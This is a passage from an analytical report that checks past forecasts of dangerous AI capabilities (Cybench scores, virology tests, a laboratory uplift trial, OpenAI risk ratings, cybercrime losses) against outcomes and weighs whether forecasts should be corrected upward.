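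Traders forecasting the whole year have done better so far. In April, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Early in the year, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of about 3.9 months, while METR's latest data suggest roughly 3.6. Measured in doublings per year, the actual pace is 1.08 times the forecast. Neither question closes until December 31, but so far any upward correction would have made the first forecast worse, and a large one would have made the second worse too.

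Other forecasts of time horizons in 2026, including the expert panel's, were too low, so the tendency to underestimate has not disappeared. But it is no longer consistent enough for forecasters to know how much to raise their estimates.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, argues that even the newest models' security abilities are in line with long-term trends. It cites a 2025 forecast by Pimpale and colleagues that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would reach 87% in early 2026. Leading models scored around 80% at the time, and Mythos later scored 93%. But the same researchers' forecast for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, used the same formula and was 16 points too low. The success of the coding forecast is therefore poor evidence that security abilities were on trend.

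### When the outcome is not the AI's skill

The third premise is most plausible for tests that a model takes alone, such as Cybench or the Virology Capabilities Test, although testing effort affects even those scores. It is least plausible for a developer's declaration, which also depends on the company's caution and the wording of its threshold.

Laboratory trials are harder to classify. The forecasters overestimated the result of an eight-week trial with beginners, so raising their forecasts would have made them less accurate. A supporter of the correction could attribute the error to the beginners' poor use of the models rather than to a misjudgment of the models themselves. METR considers it possible that trials underestimate what models can do in the real world, since other people might need months to build tools that make a model more useful. If so, a forecast that looks too high today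 could turn out to be closer to the truth about real attackers. But METR also thinks the trial suggests that the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone.

### Trying the correction on past forecasts

The simplest correction multiplies the expected improvement by a pace ratio, r, taken from other forecasts:

corrected forecast = start + r × (forecast − start)

For Cybench, the fairest source of r is the same survey's other four benchmarks, because the same people forecast them for the same date. Their pace ratios were 0.78, 1.02, 1.06 and 1.35, with a median of 1.04. Applying that median raises the Cybench forecast from 62% to 63%, still well below the actual result of 82%. Even this small improvement requires hindsight, because nobody knew the four ratios when the survey closed.

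A forecaster correcting for past underestimates in January 2025 would have had to use errors from older forecasts. The best-known error was on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the pace ratio was 7.5 in percentage points. Applying that ratio to the Cybench forecast gives an impossible 238%. The ratio in log-odds was 3.9, which gives about 98%. This log-odds correction would have made the forecast 16 points too high instead of 20 points too low, and would have roughly doubled its error in log-odds. Giving respondents the correct starting score would probably have helped more, by cutting the error to about 11 points.

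The correction does better on virology. In 2021, forecasters expected the MATH score to take almost four years to pass 50%, but it took less than one, about 23% of the expected time. The virology survey's participants typically expected AI to match a top team after 2030, at least six years away. Multiplying six years by 23% moves the forecast to around May 2026. That is still a year late, but the original forecast was at least five years late.

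However, no correction of this kind could have given the right answer, because it shortens the predicted wait without taking into account how close AI already is to the capability. OpenAI's o1 already outperformed most individual virologists on the written test when the survey was under way. The same correction would have moved the forecasts for the survey's other capabilities to 2026 or 2027, including AI enabling half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. No published trial has come close to showing that, so a correction that helped with the written test may have made other forecasts in the survey worse.

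For the laboratory trial, any upward correction would have increased the error, because the forecast that 27% of beginners with AI would complete all three tasks was already far too high. Multiplying the expected effect, in log-odds, by 1.04 would hardly change the forecast, but multiplying it by 3.9, the factor from MATH, would raise the forecast to 87%.

The questions about OpenAI's risk ratings can't test the correction properly, because all three that resolved came out "yes". Doubling the odds of each would have halved the average Brier score, from 0.26 to 0.13. Any other increase in the probabilities would also have improved the score, even one unrelated to the forecasters' views on mathematics.

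| Kind of outcome | Forecast | Direction | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Cybench score, survey | Too low | 20 points |
| Test | Cybench score, Pimpale and colleagues | Too low | 16 points |
| Test | Cybench score, Dean | Probably too low | 2 points or more |
| Test | Date of 90% on Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues | Too late | 10 months |
| Test | RE-Bench score, survey | About right | 0.03 |
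| Test | AI matching top virology team | Too late | At least 5 years |
| Measured help | Beginners with AI in the laboratory | Too high | 21.8 points |
| Declaration | OpenAI's weapons rating | Too low | 30% for an event that happened |
| Declaration | OpenAI's cybersecurity rating | Somewhat low | 60% for an event that happened |
| Declaration | OpenAI's autonomy rating | Somewhat low | 65% for an event that happened |

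Most of the hazard forecasts in the table were too low or too late. This gives only limited support for an upward correction, because four of the ten rows concern Cybench and only one concerns measured help.

### Several misses with one cause

Models that reason at length before answering arrived in late 2024, shortly before or during several of these forecasts. They raised scores on Cybench and the virology test, and OpenAI's biology declaration came after several generations of them. AISI dates its faster hacking trend from their arrival. These four surprises may therefore largely share one cause.

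Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent cases a set of related ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Four cases provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones if ρ is 0.5, and 1.2 if it is 0.8. Nobody has measured ρ for hazard forecasts, and four cases would be too few to estimate it well.

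If one new training method raised scores in mathematics, hacking and virology together, then dangerous skills did rise with general ability, at least on tests, which partly supports correcting hazard forecasts upward. But a single cause also suggests that the underestimates came from one unexpected advance rather than a habit of forecasting too low. In that case, a permanent correction would make forecasts too high in any year without a similar advance.

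Forecasters also adjust on their own after a surprise. In the AI Digest survey, forecasts for FrontierMath were too low before OpenAI announced o3 and too high afterwards. Raising the later forecasts to correct for the earlier underestimates would have made them less accurate.

The laboratory trial fits the common-cause explanation less easily, because its participants could also use reasoning models. These models surprised people who forecast test scores but did not produce a large measurable benefit for beginners, which suggests that forecast errors depend on the kind of outcome as well as the date.

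### Which questions people ask, and whom they ask

Whether hazard forecasts look too low or too high on average depends on the mix of questions. Researchers can run a benchmark on every new model, but the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Benchmark scores will therefore keep outnumbering trial results. If forecasters continue to underestimate scores and overestimate how much models help people in trials, an average over all hazard forecasts will suggest an upward correction mainly because benchmarks are easier to repeat.

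Void questions, such as the one about OpenAI's persuasion rating, can also hide evidence, and so can strict definitions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On June 12, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models. If slightly different wording had included it, the forecast would have looked much too late.

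Different groups would also need different corrections. In the laboratory trial, virologists overestimated how well beginners with AI would perform by much more than superforecasters did, so lowering everyone's forecast by the same amount would suit only one of the groups. But Parry and colleagues could not rule out that the difference was due to chance, so the evidence for separate corrections is weak.

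The AI Digest survey also provides no evidence that higher forecasts would have been more accurate overall. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than other respondents did. Epoch AI found that their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

### Forecasts that will test the explanations

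Several forecasts already on record should help distinguish three explanations. People may share a bias that makes them underestimate AI on everything, or they may start from outdated information about existing models. The errors may also depend on the kind of outcome, with forecasts too low for test scores and too high for how much AI helps people.

The 2026 AI Digest survey is the most useful source because the same people answered several kinds of questions. According to the AI Futures Project, it covered benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, and closed on January 25. Its questions on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's doubling time match the Manifold markets and will be resolved using results up to the end of December. If the same bias affects both kinds of forecast, benchmark scores and uplift should both exceed the respondents' forecasts. If the errors depend more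 on the kind of outcome, scores should exceed the forecasts while uplift falls short. If outdated information is the main problem, the errors should be largest where respondents had old starting figures, whatever the subject.

Even these results may be hard to interpret. Under the index question's rules, the organisers can adjust for changes in Epoch AI's method or declare the outcome ambiguous. The doubling-time question depends on a line fitted to the record-setting models of the previous 12 months, so one unusually good model at the end of 2025 can make progress in 2026 look slower.

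The 2026 expert panel also forecast financial losses from cybercrime, which are closer to actual harm than a hacking score. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

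| Year of losses | Median expert forecast, slow AI progress | Median expert forecast, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and another year at that rate would bring them to roughly $27 billion. If the same bias affects forecasts of both harm and skill, losses for 2026 should exceed $31 billion, given how quickly models have improved this year. If better models do not quickly lead to more successful crime, losses could stay near $25 billion or $27 billion even though hacking scores have risen sharply. If outdated information is the source of error, the error should be small, because the experts had the full figure for 2025.

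A single year's losses can't answer the question. Many of the experts expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to drive the increase, so losses could rise a lot without any improvement in AI's ability to break into computers. Recorded losses could also rise because more victims report crimes. Nobody will know until 2030 which scenario came true, so the two forecasts for 2026 can't be strictly scored before then. The figures for 2028 and 2031 will be more informative because the forecasts for the different scenarios are further apart in those years.

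The answer to the panel's question about governments depends on officials' caution as well as on AI capabilities. Companies added safeguards in 2025 before they had proof that their models required them, and governments may be just as cautious. If a government restricts a release before 2028, the median forecast will look too late, but the error could reflect officials' caution more than an underestimate of AI.

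Repeating the laboratory trial would more directly separate the models' skill from the help they give beginners. The median forecast is that 7% of beginners with AI will succeed. A result well above 7% would suggest that forecasters lowered their expectations too far after the first trial, while a result near 7% would make an upward correction for this kind of outcome hard to defend. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and notes that adding another model is fairly cheap because most of the costs are fixed. Researchers could therefore give some beginners a mid-2025 model and others a new one, and measure how much of the improvement in test scores carries over to the laboratory.
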